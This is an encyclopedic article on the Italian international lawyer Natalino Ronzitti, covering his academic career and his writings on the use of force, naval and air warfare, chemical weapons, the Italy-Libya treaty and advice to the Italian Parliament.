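# Natalino Ronzitti: career and work of an Italian international lawyer

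## Career: from Pisa to LUISS and the IAI

Natalino Ronzitti (born 10 September 1940) is an Italian international lawyer. He is emeritus professor of international law at LUISS, a private university in Rome, and an adviser to the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a foreign-policy research institute also in Rome. Much of his writing is about when a state may use armed force and what the law allows once fighting has begun, including at sea and in the air. He has also advised the Italian foreign and defence ministries and Italy's disarmament mission in Geneva. In March 2018 he wrote a study for the Italian Parliament on autonomous weapons, which are roughly those that select and attack targets without human intervention.

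### Pisa and Rome

Most of the firm dates in Ronzitti's career come from KrimDok, the criminology catalogue of the University of Tübingen. Its entry, *Ronzitti, Natalino 1940-*, lists his birthplace as Portoferraio, the main town on the island of Elba, and dates his "PhD in International Law" to 1969. The entry cites a LUISS staff page as it stood in February 2015, so the dates probably came from Ronzitti himself or from LUISS. No reliable source names his teachers or the university that awarded the degree. Italy had no research doctorate of its own until 1980, so "PhD" may be a loose translation of an older Italian qualification, or the degree may be foreign.

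His first dated post came eleven years later, in 1980, when he became professor of international law at the University of Pisa and director of its institute of international law. He stayed until 1996. From 1986 to 1990 he was also a professor at the School of Public Administration in Rome, which trains Italian civil servants. While at Pisa he published his 1985 book on military rescues of citizens abroad and his first edited volumes on naval warfare.

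He then moved to LUISS, where he almost certainly held a chair from 1997 to 2010. The KrimDok catalogue lists him as "Emeritus Professor (1997-2010)", but professors receive that title on giving up a chair and normally keep it. A programme printed in Pisa for a lecture he gave in November 2010 supports this reading, as it still lists him as full professor (*ordinario*) at LUISS. If so, he became emeritus at the end of 2010 or later.

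From 2002 to 2004, while at LUISS, Ronzitti led a national research project that had little to do with war. Financed by the Italian research ministry, it studied Italy's eastern border and its relations with its neighbours after the break-up of Yugoslavia. The project appears in a curriculum vitae on the website of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, whose research unit took part under the jurist Marco Gestri. The break-up had left Italy with Slovenia across its land border and Croatia across the Adriatic, where there had previously been one state. It also raised the question of what became of the treaties Italy had signed with Yugoslavia.

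He kept publishing after he gave up the chair. IAI's *Publications* include a 2016 volume on sanctions and a book on the conflicts in Syria and Libya from 2018, the year he turned 78.

### The 2010 lecture and his other teaching

When Ronzitti turned 70 in 2010, his former students asked him to give a lecture to mark the occasion. He spoke on 25 November at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a small public university in Pisa, about the ban on the use of force in international relations and the challenges it then faced. Although he had left Pisa for LUISS more than a decade earlier, the dean of the Pisa law faculty, Eugenio Ripepe, still came to introduce him, along with Andrea de Guttry, professor of international law at Sant'Anna.

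The organisers used Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Divieto dell'uso della forza nelle relazioni internazionali* (2010), the programme for the afternoon, to thank their teacher, and its praise is what one would expect at a birthday. Its list of the places where he had taught is more useful. Besides Pisa, LUISS and the School of Public Administration, the list has:

- the Naval Academy in Livorno, which trains officers of the Italian navy and lies a short drive from Pisa
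- "Virginia University" in the United States
- the University of Paris II
- Alexandria University in Egypt
- the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, the university of the Russian foreign ministry
- the Hague Academy of International Law, which invites specialists to give short courses to students and young lawyers from many countries.

These posts are undated and were not all of the same kind. The IAI's profile, *Natalino Ronzitti*, describes him as an invited professor (*professeur invité*) at Paris II and often a guest professor at Alexandria. He gave a course at the Hague Academy. His post at the Naval Academy fits most closely with his books, since naval officers have to apply the law of war at sea.

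### Two branches of the law of war

The former students sorted his writings into a few fields. They put the use of force first and noted that he had worked on both of its branches, *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello*. The other fields included the law of the sea, Italy's relations with its neighbours, and the place of international rules in national legal systems.

Use-of-force law (*jus ad bellum*) governs whether a state may resort to armed force. Its central rule is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter. Distefano, in *Use of Force*, describes it as the first comprehensive ban on force between states, because the Briand-Kellogg Pact of 1928 covered only the waging of war, while the Charter also forbids forcible measures short of war. A state may still defend itself against an armed attack, use force with the authorisation of the UN Security Council, or send troops to another state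 with that state's consent. Lawyers disagree about much of the rest, including whether a state may strike first against an expected attack or send soldiers to rescue its citizens abroad.

International humanitarian law (*jus in bello*) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may use force. It protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and restricts which weapons the parties may use and how. Much of it is in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements them for international armed conflicts.

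Lawyers keep the law on when states may use force separate from humanitarian law because, if the rules on conduct depended on who was in the right, each side would declare itself the victim and consider itself free of them. Humanitarian law therefore binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. A state lawfully defending itself commits a war crime if it deliberately bombs civilians, and a captured soldier from the aggressor's army is still entitled to treatment as a prisoner of war. Whether an intervention was legal is thus a separate question from whether any particular attack in it was. Many specialists work mainly on one branch. Ronzitti chose the law on the use of force for his birthday lecture, and one of the two textbooks that the programme singles out, a manual on the law of armed conflict, is mostly about humanitarian law.

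### The Institut de droit international

The organisers in Pisa treated his associate membership of the Institut de droit international as the highest honour of his academic career.

The Institut is a private academy of international lawyers. Eleven of them founded it in 1873 to work on the development of international law free of government influence, according to the American Law Institute's *Catherine Kessedjian Elected Associate by the Institute of International Law*. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1904, and the Graduate Institute's *Professor Viñuales Elected to the Institut de Droit International* (2019) calls it "generally considered the most authoritative world academy of international law". It picks a question, appoints a rapporteur to prepare it, and then debates and votes on a resolution. The resolutions are not binding, but lawyers cite them as evidence of what the law is or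 should become.

The statutes of the Institut de Droit international (2017), which it publishes in French, describe it as a purely scientific body with no official character. One of its aims is to help maintain peace or promote observance of the laws of war, which is close to Ronzitti's own field. The statutes also make some allowance for members close to their governments. When the Institut takes up a question in dispute between states, members from those states may argue their view but must abstain from the vote.

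The Institut has two main ranks, associate and full member. It elects associates from among people who have served international law in theory or in practice. Associates take part in debates and vote on nearly everything except the election of officers and honorary members. An associate becomes a full member, without a second election, after taking part in three sessions. For each session, the associate must be present at least half the time and, in the opinion of the Institut's governing bureau, contribute substantially to the work.

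Ronzitti has moved from associate to full member of the Institut de Droit international. He was an associate in November 2010, and the undated biography in the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law, *Mr. Natalino Ronzitti*, gives him the same rank. The more recent IAI profile, which describes him as emeritus, lists him as a "Member". Neither his election as an associate nor his promotion has a published date. The Institut held sessions at Naples in 2009, Rhodes in 2011, Tokyo in 2013 and Tallinn in 2015. It elects associates at its sessions, so he must have joined at Naples or earlier. It announces new full members at the start of a session, so his promotion can hardly have come before Rhodes. If he joined at Naples and three later sessions had to count, he would have qualified only after Tallinn, at the age of 74 or 75.

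Ronzitti's election to the Institut de Droit international is good evidence that leading international lawyers rated his work highly, but weaker evidence of how anyone outside that circle regarded it. The Institut's *Welcome message from the Secretary-General* says that members have always come from "among the most distinguished specialists in our discipline". *Unveiling the Legal Conscience of the Civilized World* (2023), a critical article about the Institut, compares it to a club. Nobody can apply. Sitting members invite candidates and then vote on them, and the number of members and associates under the age of 80 is capped at 132.

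### The IAI and the government posts

The Olivetti Foundation and two cultural and political associations set up the IAI in 1965 on the initiative of Altiero Spinelli, an early campaigner for a federal Europe. The IAI is closer to government than a university law faculty usually is. It works regularly with the Italian foreign and defence ministries, Parliament, and international bodies such as the European Commission and NATO. nonproliferation.eu's *Istituto Affari Internazionali* describes it as an independent think tank and the leading Italian centre for the study of defence and security.

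Ronzitti's title at the IAI varies. His profile on the institute's site calls him an "advisory expert", while a 2016 item under the IAI's *News > International law* calls him "IAI scientific advisor", as does KrimDok. Neither term suggests a staff job, and nothing indicates that the different wording reflects a change of role. The institute does not say when he started, but it was before he retired, because his biography in the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law lists him as both holder of the LUISS chair and advisory expert for the IAI.

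According to the same biography, he has been an adviser to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Ministry of Defence, and legal adviser to the Italian mission to the Conference on Disarmament.

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is where 65 member states, including Italy, negotiate multilateral arms-control treaties. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text or even the programme of work. Its members negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, and most of the text of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but they could not agree on another treaty in the next two decades. A legal adviser to a national mission there typically works on the wording of treaties, checking what a proposed clause would oblige the state to do and whether it fits with treaties the state has already signed.

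No source gives dates for any of the three posts. They must have begun by about 2010, because the biography that lists them describes him as still holding the LUISS chair. The organisers of the birthday lecture also wrote that he had often acted on behalf of the Italian state in international settings. Much of his advising therefore ran alongside his teaching.

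## Books on the use of force and on war at sea and in the air

In 1985 Ronzitti published *Rescuing Nationals Abroad through Military Coercion and Intervention on Grounds of Humanity*, a book of just over 200 pages about whether a state may send troops into another country, without that country's consent, to save people in danger there. These people may be the state's own citizens, or "nationals", or they may be others, such as a population mistreated by its own government. Ronzitti calls the second kind of rescue "intervention on grounds of humanity".

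### What the Charter leaves open

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force against a state's "territorial integrity" or "political independence", and force that conflicts with the UN's purposes in any other way. Article 51 recognises the right of self-defence against an armed attack. In a draft for its Santiago session, the Institut de droit international (2007) said that self-defence is an exception to the ban and that lawyers must treat it as one. A state that relies on self-defence must therefore show that its case falls within the exception.

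Neither article mentions citizens in danger abroad. In *The Right of Intervention for the Protection of Nationals*, Raby (1989) reports that nearly all writers, Ronzitti included, agree that before 1945 a state could lawfully send troops to rescue them. The older law required that the citizens face an imminent threat of injury, that the local government be unwilling or unable to protect them, and that the rescuers do no more than bring them to safety. Lawyers disagree about whether this right survived the Charter, and Raby, who draws heavily on Ronzitti's book, comes to the opposite conclusion from his.

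If the words about territorial integrity and political independence limit the ban, a raid that takes no territory and leaves the government in place may fall outside it. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie concluded from the records of the negotiations that the drafters added the words only to give small states a firmer guarantee. If he is right, the ban covers any armed entry without consent.

### Ronzitti's answer

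Ronzitti took the strict view. He read Article 2(4) as a general principle that a narrow, literal reading would defeat. He found support in the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which adds "sovereignty" to the interests listed in Article 2(4). He thought this addition could make "even a mere entry into foreign territory" an act of aggression. On this view, a rescue is a use of force like any other, even if it is brief and well motivated.

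State practice since 1945 was less clear. Ronzitti reviewed the cases, including the Belgian intervention in the Congo in 1960 and the American landing in the Dominican Republic in 1965. He noticed that governments opposed to a rescue often avoided the legal question. They disputed whether the foreigners had been mistreated, but did not say whether mistreatment would have made a rescue lawful. This suggested to him that these governments were not convinced such rescues were illegal.

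Egypt, which had long opposed any intervention on its soil to protect foreigners, even changed its position. In 1978 Egyptians were among the hostages in Cyprus. The Cypriot government let an Egyptian military aircraft land at Larnaca but forbade any military action, and the Egyptian troops attacked anyway. Two years later, after an American attempt to rescue hostages in Iran had failed, Egypt offered to help with another attempt.

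Ronzitti stated his conclusion most plainly in a 1986 chapter that Raby quotes. He assumed that customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding, forbids rescue without consent. But he distinguished this from the peremptory part of the ban (*jus cogens*), which the international community as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. He counted about a dozen cases since the Charter in which states had used or threatened force to rescue their citizens. Given that much contrary practice, he did not consider a rescue a breach of the peremptory rule.

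The distinction matters because a state cannot consent to the breach of a peremptory rule. If rescue broke such a rule, troops would be acting illegally even when the local government had invited them, and Raby points out that nobody believes this. International law also bars states from pleading necessity, an excuse for breaking a rule to escape a grave danger, when the rule is peremptory. On Ronzitti's view, rescuers have no right to act but might still be able to plead necessity.

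His reading of Article 2(4) leaves even less room for intervention on grounds of humanity. If a short raid to free a state's own citizens breaches the ban on force, a longer operation to protect a foreign population from its government does so more clearly. Szalay (2024) notes in *Forcible protection of third-country nationals abroad in international law* that, in practice, states evacuating their own citizens often bring out foreigners as well, although legal writing treats these operations mostly as the protection of nationals.

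### Entebbe

The Israeli raid on Entebbe in 1976, one of the cases Ronzitti reviewed, is the standard example. Beyerlin (1977) recounts the facts in *Die israelische Befreiungsaktion von Entebbe in völkerrechtlicher Sicht*. On 27 June four hijackers, two Germans and two Iraqis, seized a French Airbus with 248 passengers and twelve crew soon after it left Athens. They took it via Benghazi to Entebbe in Uganda, where five more joined them. While the Ugandan army sealed off the airport, the hijackers held the hostages in the airport building and demanded the release of prisoners, 40 of them in Israel. On the night of 3 July Israeli troops landed without Uganda's consent and freed the hostages by force. According to *The Israelis in Entebbe* (Umozurike, 1979), the troops were there for about 90 minutes.

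In the Security Council, Uganda's foreign minister called the raid aggression against his country's sovereignty and territorial integrity. The Israeli ambassador replied that Israel had a right and a duty to act, and had acted only for humanitarian reasons. Obregón Fernández (2024), in *A propósito de "7 días en Entebbe"*, finds that Israel made two main legal arguments, self-defence and an early form of the claim that a state may act where the local government is unwilling or unable to.

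The self-defence argument is difficult to sustain because Article 51 requires an armed attack, and it is doubtful that private hijackers who seize a French plane have attacked Israel. Raby allows that an attack on people because of their nationality might sometimes count as an attack on their state. Even then, Israel would have to attribute the hijackers' acts to Uganda. In its 1980 judgment on the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice held that the original attack would count as Iran's own only if a state organ had charged the militants with carrying it out. Under that test, help that Ugandan soldiers gave after the plane had landed may not be enough.

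If self-defence does not justify the Entebbe raid, Israel's case depends on the narrow reading of Article 2(4). Leonard Salter, whom Raby quotes, thought this reading clearly applied because the operation lasted less than an hour and Israel wanted nothing in Uganda except the captives. On Ronzitti's reading, the raid was still prohibited because it broke the ordinary rule, though not the peremptory one.

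The case law tends to support Ronzitti but does not settle the point. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain argued that its navy's action in Albanian waters had not threatened Albania's territorial integrity or political independence. The Court still found a violation of sovereignty, and dismissed the alleged right of intervention as "the manifestation of a policy of force". Alcala and Nasu (2023), in *The Protection of Nationals Abroad and Non-Combatant Evacuation Operations*, write that few lawyers endorse the narrow reading. They add that in 2015 the Court treated the mere presence of foreign troops as a violation of sovereignty, but did not decide whether this was also an unlawful use of force.

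Some governments did address the legal question directly. Völkerrechtsblog's *Revisiting the UK's 2011 Rescue of Nationals from Libya* cites Panama and Romania, which responded to Entebbe by denying that any intervention without consent, even a rescue, could be lawful. Their responses are a reason not to read too much into other governments' silence.

### The case for a right of rescue

Raby used Ronzitti's evidence to argue that the right exists. In his view, it is enough to show that the Charter did not extinguish the old right, which takes less evidence than proving that a new one arose after 1945. He argued that a government that disputes only the facts of a rescue implicitly accepts the rule that would apply to those facts. Raby also pointed to the drafting history of the definition of aggression. The Soviet Union proposed in 1933, and again in 1952, to say expressly that danger to foreign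 residents could not justify an attack, but the clause dropped out both times.

Raby's argument is weak where it relies on what governments left unsaid. A diplomat who replies that nobody was in danger has picked the easiest answer and has not necessarily conceded anything about the law. Ronzitti's more modest conclusion from the same debates holds up better. Raby also gave extra weight to the opinion of Western states because their citizens are the most likely to need rescuing. But these are also the states that send the troops, and most developing countries and the Soviet bloc had denied that the right existed.

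His practical argument is harder to answer. Hostages may die within hours, the UN cannot act that fast, and long negotiations can make a later rescue deadlier. In such cases, a flat ban would require a government to do nothing.

Raby offered necessity as an alternative for lawyers who could not accept a right of rescue. Under conditions that the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, drafted in 1980, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. Raby thought that a brief raid to save lives would usually qualify, and he relied on Ronzitti to show that no peremptory rule prevented this. But he admitted that states had almost never pleaded necessity for a rescue. Alcala and Nasu add that the Commission eventually left the legality of military action abroad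 to the rules on the use of force, so the plea is a poor substitute for a legal basis.

Several journals soon reviewed Ronzitti's book. Meyer (1987), of the British Red Cross, reviewed it in the *American Journal of International Law*, and other reviews appeared in the *International Review of the Red Cross* (1987), the *Netherlands International Law Review* (1987) and the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*. Alcala and Nasu, who teach at the US Military Academy, still cited it in 2023 among the general works on the subject, and found that states had not reached a consensus.

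Governments mostly justify rescuing their citizens abroad by pleading consent or self-defence, but not consistently. The United States relied on self-defence for its failed mission in Iran in 1980. For Grenada in 1983, it claimed a separate right to protect its citizens and said that it was not invoking self-defence. Britain flew its citizens out of Libya in 2011 but kept its position vague until January 2026, when the Foreign Office appeared to confirm, in reply to an enquiry that Völkerrechtsblog published, that Libya had not consented.

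The argument for the strict view is stronger now than it was in 1985. Russia has spoken of protecting its nationals in connection with Georgia, Crimea and the invasion of Ukraine. A chapter of the book outlined in GLOBALCIT's *Protecting Nationals Abroad and the Reconceptualization of Sovereignty* covers this history. A forthcoming chapter, *The protection of nationals abroad* (2025), warns that the doctrine can erode the foundations of use-of-force law. Its subtitle describes a move from "unlawful yet tolerated" to "unlawful and intolerable", and Ronzitti's position was close to the first.

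Ronzitti returned to the law on resorting to force twenty years later. With Michael Bothe and Mary Ellen O'Connell he edited *Redefining Sovereignty* (2005), on the use of force after the Cold War. In that period NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authorisation, and the United States invoked self-defence against al-Qaeda, which is not a state. Both actions raised the question of whether states were changing the Charter's rules or breaking them. His article *The Expanding Law of Self-Defence* (2006) has 41 citations in Scopus.

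### War at sea and in the air

Israel also made a minor argument that the Entebbe kidnappings were piracy. Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and try those on board. But the treaty definition of piracy covers violence for private ends, and on the high seas it requires an attack from one ship or aircraft on another. On the usual reading, it excludes hijackers who board as passengers and act for a political cause. The same problem arises in *Maritime Terrorism and International Law*, the volume Ronzitti edited in 1990.

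In October 1985 Palestinian gunmen seized the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro* and killed an American passenger. Italy, Austria and Egypt then proposed a treaty, which a conference in Rome adopted in 1988. The treaty makes it an offence to seize a ship by force, whatever the motive, and requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory to extradite or prosecute them.

The law of naval warfare has a different weakness, its age. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states adopted most of the treaties in the early twentieth century, eight of them in 1907 alone, and later conflicts showed that the rules were obsolete. Ronzitti's *The Law of Naval Warfare* (1988) collects these treaties with commentaries by specialists. Almond (1991) reviewed it for the *Naval War College Review*, a journal of the US Navy's staff college.

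The rules for submarines show how the law aged. The collection includes a treaty on submarines, signed in Washington in 1922, that never came into force. Later agreements, in 1930 and 1936, applied to submarines the rule for surface warships that they must bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, unless it resists or refuses to stop. A submarine, unlike a cruiser, has no room to take people aboard, and it gives up its main protection by surfacing. In the Second World War the navies on both sides sank merchant ships without warning. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but did not base his sentence on that breach, partly because the British and Americans had done much the same.

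The Hague Academy published Ronzitti's 188-page course, *Le droit humanitaire applicable aux conflits armés en mer* ("humanitarian law applicable to armed conflicts at sea"), in 1993. It appeared while experts and government officials were working on the San Remo Manual, a restatement that updated the law of naval war and was finished in 1994. The manual is not a treaty, so states are bound only by those of its rules that already bind them.

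In May 2013 the IAI published his paper on peacetime maritime security cooperation between the EU and the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies. Much of the Gulf's oil leaves through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, where the law on passage is unsettled. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, ships and aircraft have a right of transit through such straits, and the coastal states may not suspend it. Iran had signed the convention but not ratified it, and maintained that only parties could claim this right. The United States, which is not a party, answered that transit passage is customary law and open to everyone.

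Ronzitti and Gabriella Venturini edited *The Law of Air Warfare* in 2006, when no treaty in force set out general rules for air combat. A commission of jurists had drafted such rules at The Hague in 1922 and 1923, but states never adopted them. Additional Protocol I fills only part of the gap. Its rules protecting civilians from attack cover air strikes on land targets but otherwise leave the law of war at sea and in the air unchanged. They apply to a pilot who bombs a port, for example, but if the same pilot attacks a tanker in mid-ocean, the limits come from custom and the old naval treaties.

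### The two textbooks

Ronzitti also wrote two textbooks, both published by Giappichelli in Turin, and has kept revising them. The general one was called *Introduzione al diritto internazionale* ("Introduction to international law") through its fifth edition. That edition added paragraphs on the law of the sea and on what happens to a state's rights and duties when another replaces it, according to IAI's *Introduzione al diritto internazionale* (2016). By the sixth edition, the title was shortened to *Diritto internazionale*. IAI's *Diritto internazionale* (2019) lists journalists who cover foreign affairs among the textbook's intended readers. The seventh edition came out in 2023, when Ronzitti was 82 or 83.

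*Diritto internazionale dei conflitti armati* ("International law of armed conflict") is closer to his own research. It too has reached a seventh edition, of 457 pages. IAI's *Diritto internazionale dei conflitti armati* (2021) explains that the book has always had three parts, on use-of-force law, humanitarian law and disarmament. The sixth edition had concentrated on new developments in use-of-force law, so for the seventh Ronzitti turned to humanitarian law and added some short paragraphs. The University of Parma lists the book first among the Italian titles in its humanitarian law *Bibliografia*, ahead of the Italian defence staff's manual.

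It is unclear whether the book discusses autonomous weapons. Giappichelli's contents list has headings for the means and methods of combat, the ban on particular weapons, and nuclear weapons, but none of these mentions autonomy. The new paragraphs would have been a natural place for the subject, since the edition covers developments up to early 2021 and Ronzitti had written *Uso e sviluppo delle armi autonome*, his study for Parliament, in 2018.

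## Arms control and advice to Italian institutions

Ronzitti advised Italy's mission in Geneva on disarmament, and his textbook on armed conflict has a part on the subject. His legal advice to the government appears to be unpublished, as such advice usually is. But some of what he wrote for Parliament is public, as are his books and papers on questions Italian governments had to decide.

### Chemical weapons

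In 1998 Ronzitti, the German lawyer Michael Bothe and the Finnish lawyer Allan Rosas edited *The New Chemical Weapons Convention: Implementation and Prospects*. The book appeared when governments were just starting to apply the 1993 Convention, which came into force in April 1997. The United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law dates the three editors' earlier volume, on the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, to 1997.

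The older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but it did not stop states from developing, producing or storing gas. Many states also reserved the right to retaliate with gas, which made the Protocol largely a ban on first use. Governments that wanted to be able to retaliate had a reason to keep stockpiles. The Protocol also had no inspectors. Italy joined in 1928 but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Iraq, another party, used gas against Iran in the 1980s.

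Members of the 1993 Convention may not make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and must declare and destroy any they have. But many poisonous chemicals have ordinary uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks, is one step away from mustard gas. The Convention therefore counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and amounts that fit that use. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance at military sites and civilian chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand an inspection at short notice, though none did so in the first 25 years.

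A ban on possession gives inspectors a chance of finding a stockpile before anyone uses it, whereas a breach of a ban on use can be detected only after an attack. But inspections are expensive and intrusive, and a determined government can still cheat. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

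The Convention also depends on national law. Each member has to criminalize the forbidden activities and give inspectors access to private factories, so lawyers still had a lot of work to do after the negotiations ended.

It is unknown whether Ronzitti helped negotiate the Convention. The Conference on Disarmament worked on the text until 1992, but his undated post with the Italian mission there may have come later. His biographies do not connect the post with chemical weapons. The 1998 book is not proof that he took part, since academics often write about treaties they did not help negotiate.

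### The treaty with Libya

Italy invaded Libya in 1911 and ruled it as a colony until the Second World War. Libyan demands for compensation then strained relations for decades. On 30 August 2008 the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, and the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, signed a friendship treaty in Benghazi to settle the dispute. Ronzitti, who had led the research project on Italy's eastern neighbours a few years earlier, now turned to Libya.

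In *The Treaty on Friendship, Partnership and Cooperation between Italy and Libya*, Ronzitti (2009) described each side's promises. Italy would build $5 billion worth of infrastructure in Libya, spending $250 million a year for 20 years. Italian companies would do the work and Italy would manage the funds, so no money would go to Libya. The Italian government would raise the money through a tax on large oil and gas companies based in Italy, which in practice meant ENI. Italy also promised scholarships, help for people injured by mines, and the return of archaeological objects.

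Libya promised to reach an agreement on its debts to Italian companies and to give visas to the Italians it had expelled in 1970. It also agreed to work with Italy against illegal migration. Mixed crews would patrol about 2,000 km of Libyan coast in Italian boats, and Italy and the EU would jointly pay for a satellite system to monitor the land borders.

The article is an edited version of an IAI paper dated 11 May 2009 in *Documenti IAI*, European Sources Online's catalogue of the institute's papers. Ronzitti also wrote a study of the treaty for the Senate, dated January 2009. The law authorising ratification is dated 6 February, so senators probably had his study before they voted.

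Ronzitti found several legal problems with the treaty. Italian companies claimed about €620 million from Libya, but the treaty set neither the amount nor a date for payment. Some suggested that Italy deduct the debt from its instalments. Ronzitti thought this legally difficult, because the treaty specified how much Italy owed but not how much Libya owed, and he warned that deducting the debt would end the treaty. The treaty also provided no compensation for the roughly 20,000 expelled Italians. Italy itself set aside €150 million for them, less than they were claiming.

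Each state also promised not to let anyone launch hostile acts against the other from its territory. Italian media asked whether Italy could reconcile this with its membership of NATO. Ronzitti thought it could, because the clause refers to international law and so permits operations in self-defence or with UN authorisation. He expected difficulty only in less clear cases, for example if the American fleet sailed from its Italian bases into the Gulf of Sidra, which Libya claims as its own waters, to assert the freedom of the high seas.

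The clause became relevant in March 2011, when the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya and allied aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces from Italian bases. Ronzitti read the treaty as allowing this, but Italian ministers did not need his argument because they had already declared the treaty suspended in practice.

Ronzitti examined migration less closely. He noted that Libya had not joined the 1951 Refugee Convention. He thought the friendship treaty's reference to the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights might at least allow Italy to ask Libya to respect the Declaration. But he mostly reported other people's worries that the authorities might turn migrants back and leave them in the desert, and he did not discuss Italy's own duties under the European Convention on Human Rights.

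Those duties were decisive in the Hirsi case. On 6 May 2009, a few days before the IAI paper came out, Italian ships intercepted about 200 migrants at sea and took them to Tripoli. In 2012, the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment by exposing the migrants to the risk of such treatment in Libya.

Ronzitti judged the treaty favourably overall. He considered its costs substantial but called it "a good framework for a real partnership", and said much would depend on how the two governments carried it out and what happened to the Libyan regime. The regime fell in 2011. In July 2018 the two countries' foreign ministers agreed to reactivate the treaty, according to The Migrant Project's *Italy renews friendship pact with Libya to block migrants*.

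### Article 11 of the Constitution

Under Article 11 of its Constitution, Italy "rejects war as an instrument of aggression against the freedom of other peoples" and as a means of settling international disputes. Italy also accepts, on equal terms with other states, the limits on its sovereignty needed for an order that ensures peace and justice among nations, and commits to promoting international organisations with that aim.

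The Constitution came into force in 1948, before NATO or the European Communities existed. The Constituent Assembly wrote Article 11 mainly with the United Nations in mind. Since then, the Constitutional Court has relied on the clause about sovereignty to give European law precedence over Italian statutes. Italian troops have served in many missions abroad, and in 1999 Italian aircraft took part in NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

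In *L'articolo 11 della Costituzione*, Ronzitti (2013) and six other lawyers re-examined the article in light of these changes. The book came out of an IAI research project, which the institute presented in Rome in November 2012 under the patronage of the Italian president. Lorenza Carlassare wrote about the framers' intentions. Giuseppe de Vergottini discussed the rejection of war together with the sending of troops abroad and the international ban on force. Other chapters deal with the European Union, the United Nations, NATO and the duty to promote international organisations.

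This plan gives the later parts of the article as much attention as the rejection of war. Read as a whole, the article supports taking part in a UN operation to restore peace, whereas the opening words alone make almost any mission beyond the defence of Italy seem doubtful. Under the broader reading, however, a government may cite membership of an organisation to excuse a war that the opening words forbid. NATO is the difficult case, because it is a military alliance and cannot authorise force against other states as the Security Council can.

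Ronzitti titled his concluding chapter "the permanent validity of Article 11", and the book's subtitle calls the article a bulwark of Italy's international vocation. He evidently saw no need to replace the article. A 2016 law requires missions abroad to comply with Article 11 and international law, and makes Parliament responsible for authorising them. The law is compatible with the book's approach, but there is no evidence that the book influenced it.

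He also wrote *The Reform of the UN Security Council*, an IAI paper that European Sources Online lists under July 2010. By then, Italy had opposed new permanent seats on the Council since the 1990s.

Ronzitti probably led the IAI's project on sanctions, but there is no direct confirmation that he organised or chaired its conference "Coercive Diplomacy, Sanctions and International Law", held in Rome on 13 February 2015. The list of events in the Camera dei deputati's *Attività istituzionale e situazione finanziaria degli enti nel 2015* does not name the organiser. Chiara Franco's IAI paper of March 2015 and Ronzitti's 2016 volume on sanctions have the same title as the conference.

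### Notes for Parliament

Ronzitti advised Parliament most directly through the Osservatorio di politica internazionale ("observatory of international politics"). According to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Osservatorio di politica internazionale*, the Senate, the Chamber of Deputies and the ministry run it jointly under a 2009 agreement. They have outside research institutes write about subjects that matter to Italian foreign policy.

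These institutes include the IAI and ISPI in Milan, which together published yearbooks on Italian foreign policy. Ronzitti edited the yearbooks with Alessandro Colombo. The IAI dates the project to 2008, a year before the formal agreement, in an account of its work included in the Camera dei deputati's *Attività istituzionale e situazione finanziaria degli enti nel 2014*. The IAI writes short notes on single topics, longer studies, and a quarterly report on relations between the EU and the United States. The readers are mainly members of the foreign affairs and defence committees, parliamentary delegations to international bodies, and diplomats.

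Ronzitti (2008) wrote one of the early notes, number 15, *La lotta alla pirateria al largo delle coste della Somalia*, on the fight against Somali piracy. Its printed date is 10 March 2008, which may be a mistake, since it would mean that fifteen notes came out in the first ten weeks of the project's first year.

In April 2015 he wrote note number 55, on a bill to make torture a crime. Parliament had approved the UN Convention against Torture in 1988 without creating such an offence. In *Immunità e crimine internazionale di tortura*, Ronzitti (2015) explained that approving the treaty was not enough because it sets no penalty. Italian courts therefore had to fall back on offences such as assault or unlawful arrest, which generally had shorter time limits for prosecution. Italy's highest criminal court had pointed to the problem in 2012, in a case about police violence at the 2001 G8 summit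 in Genoa.

Ronzitti welcomed the bill but objected to its article on immunity, which he thought confused two kinds of protection. The article denied "diplomatic immunity" to any foreigner who was being prosecuted for torture, or had been convicted of it, by another state or an international court.

Functional immunity covers what any official does on behalf of a state, because international law treats the act as the state's own. It continues after the official leaves office, but Ronzitti held that it does not cover international crimes such as torture, citing a resolution that the Institut de droit international adopted in Naples in 2009. This exception was less settled than he suggested, as eight members of the UN's International Law Commission voted against a similar rule when the Commission provisionally adopted it in 2017.

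Personal immunity protects a few people from foreign courts while they hold office, whatever they may have done, including heads of state, heads of government, foreign ministers, and diplomats in the country that receives them. In 2002 the International Court of Justice upheld it for a serving Congolese foreign minister whom Belgium wanted to arrest. The immunity ends when the person leaves office, or earlier if their own state waives it. Ronzitti added that it does not prevent an arrest at the request of the International Criminal Court.

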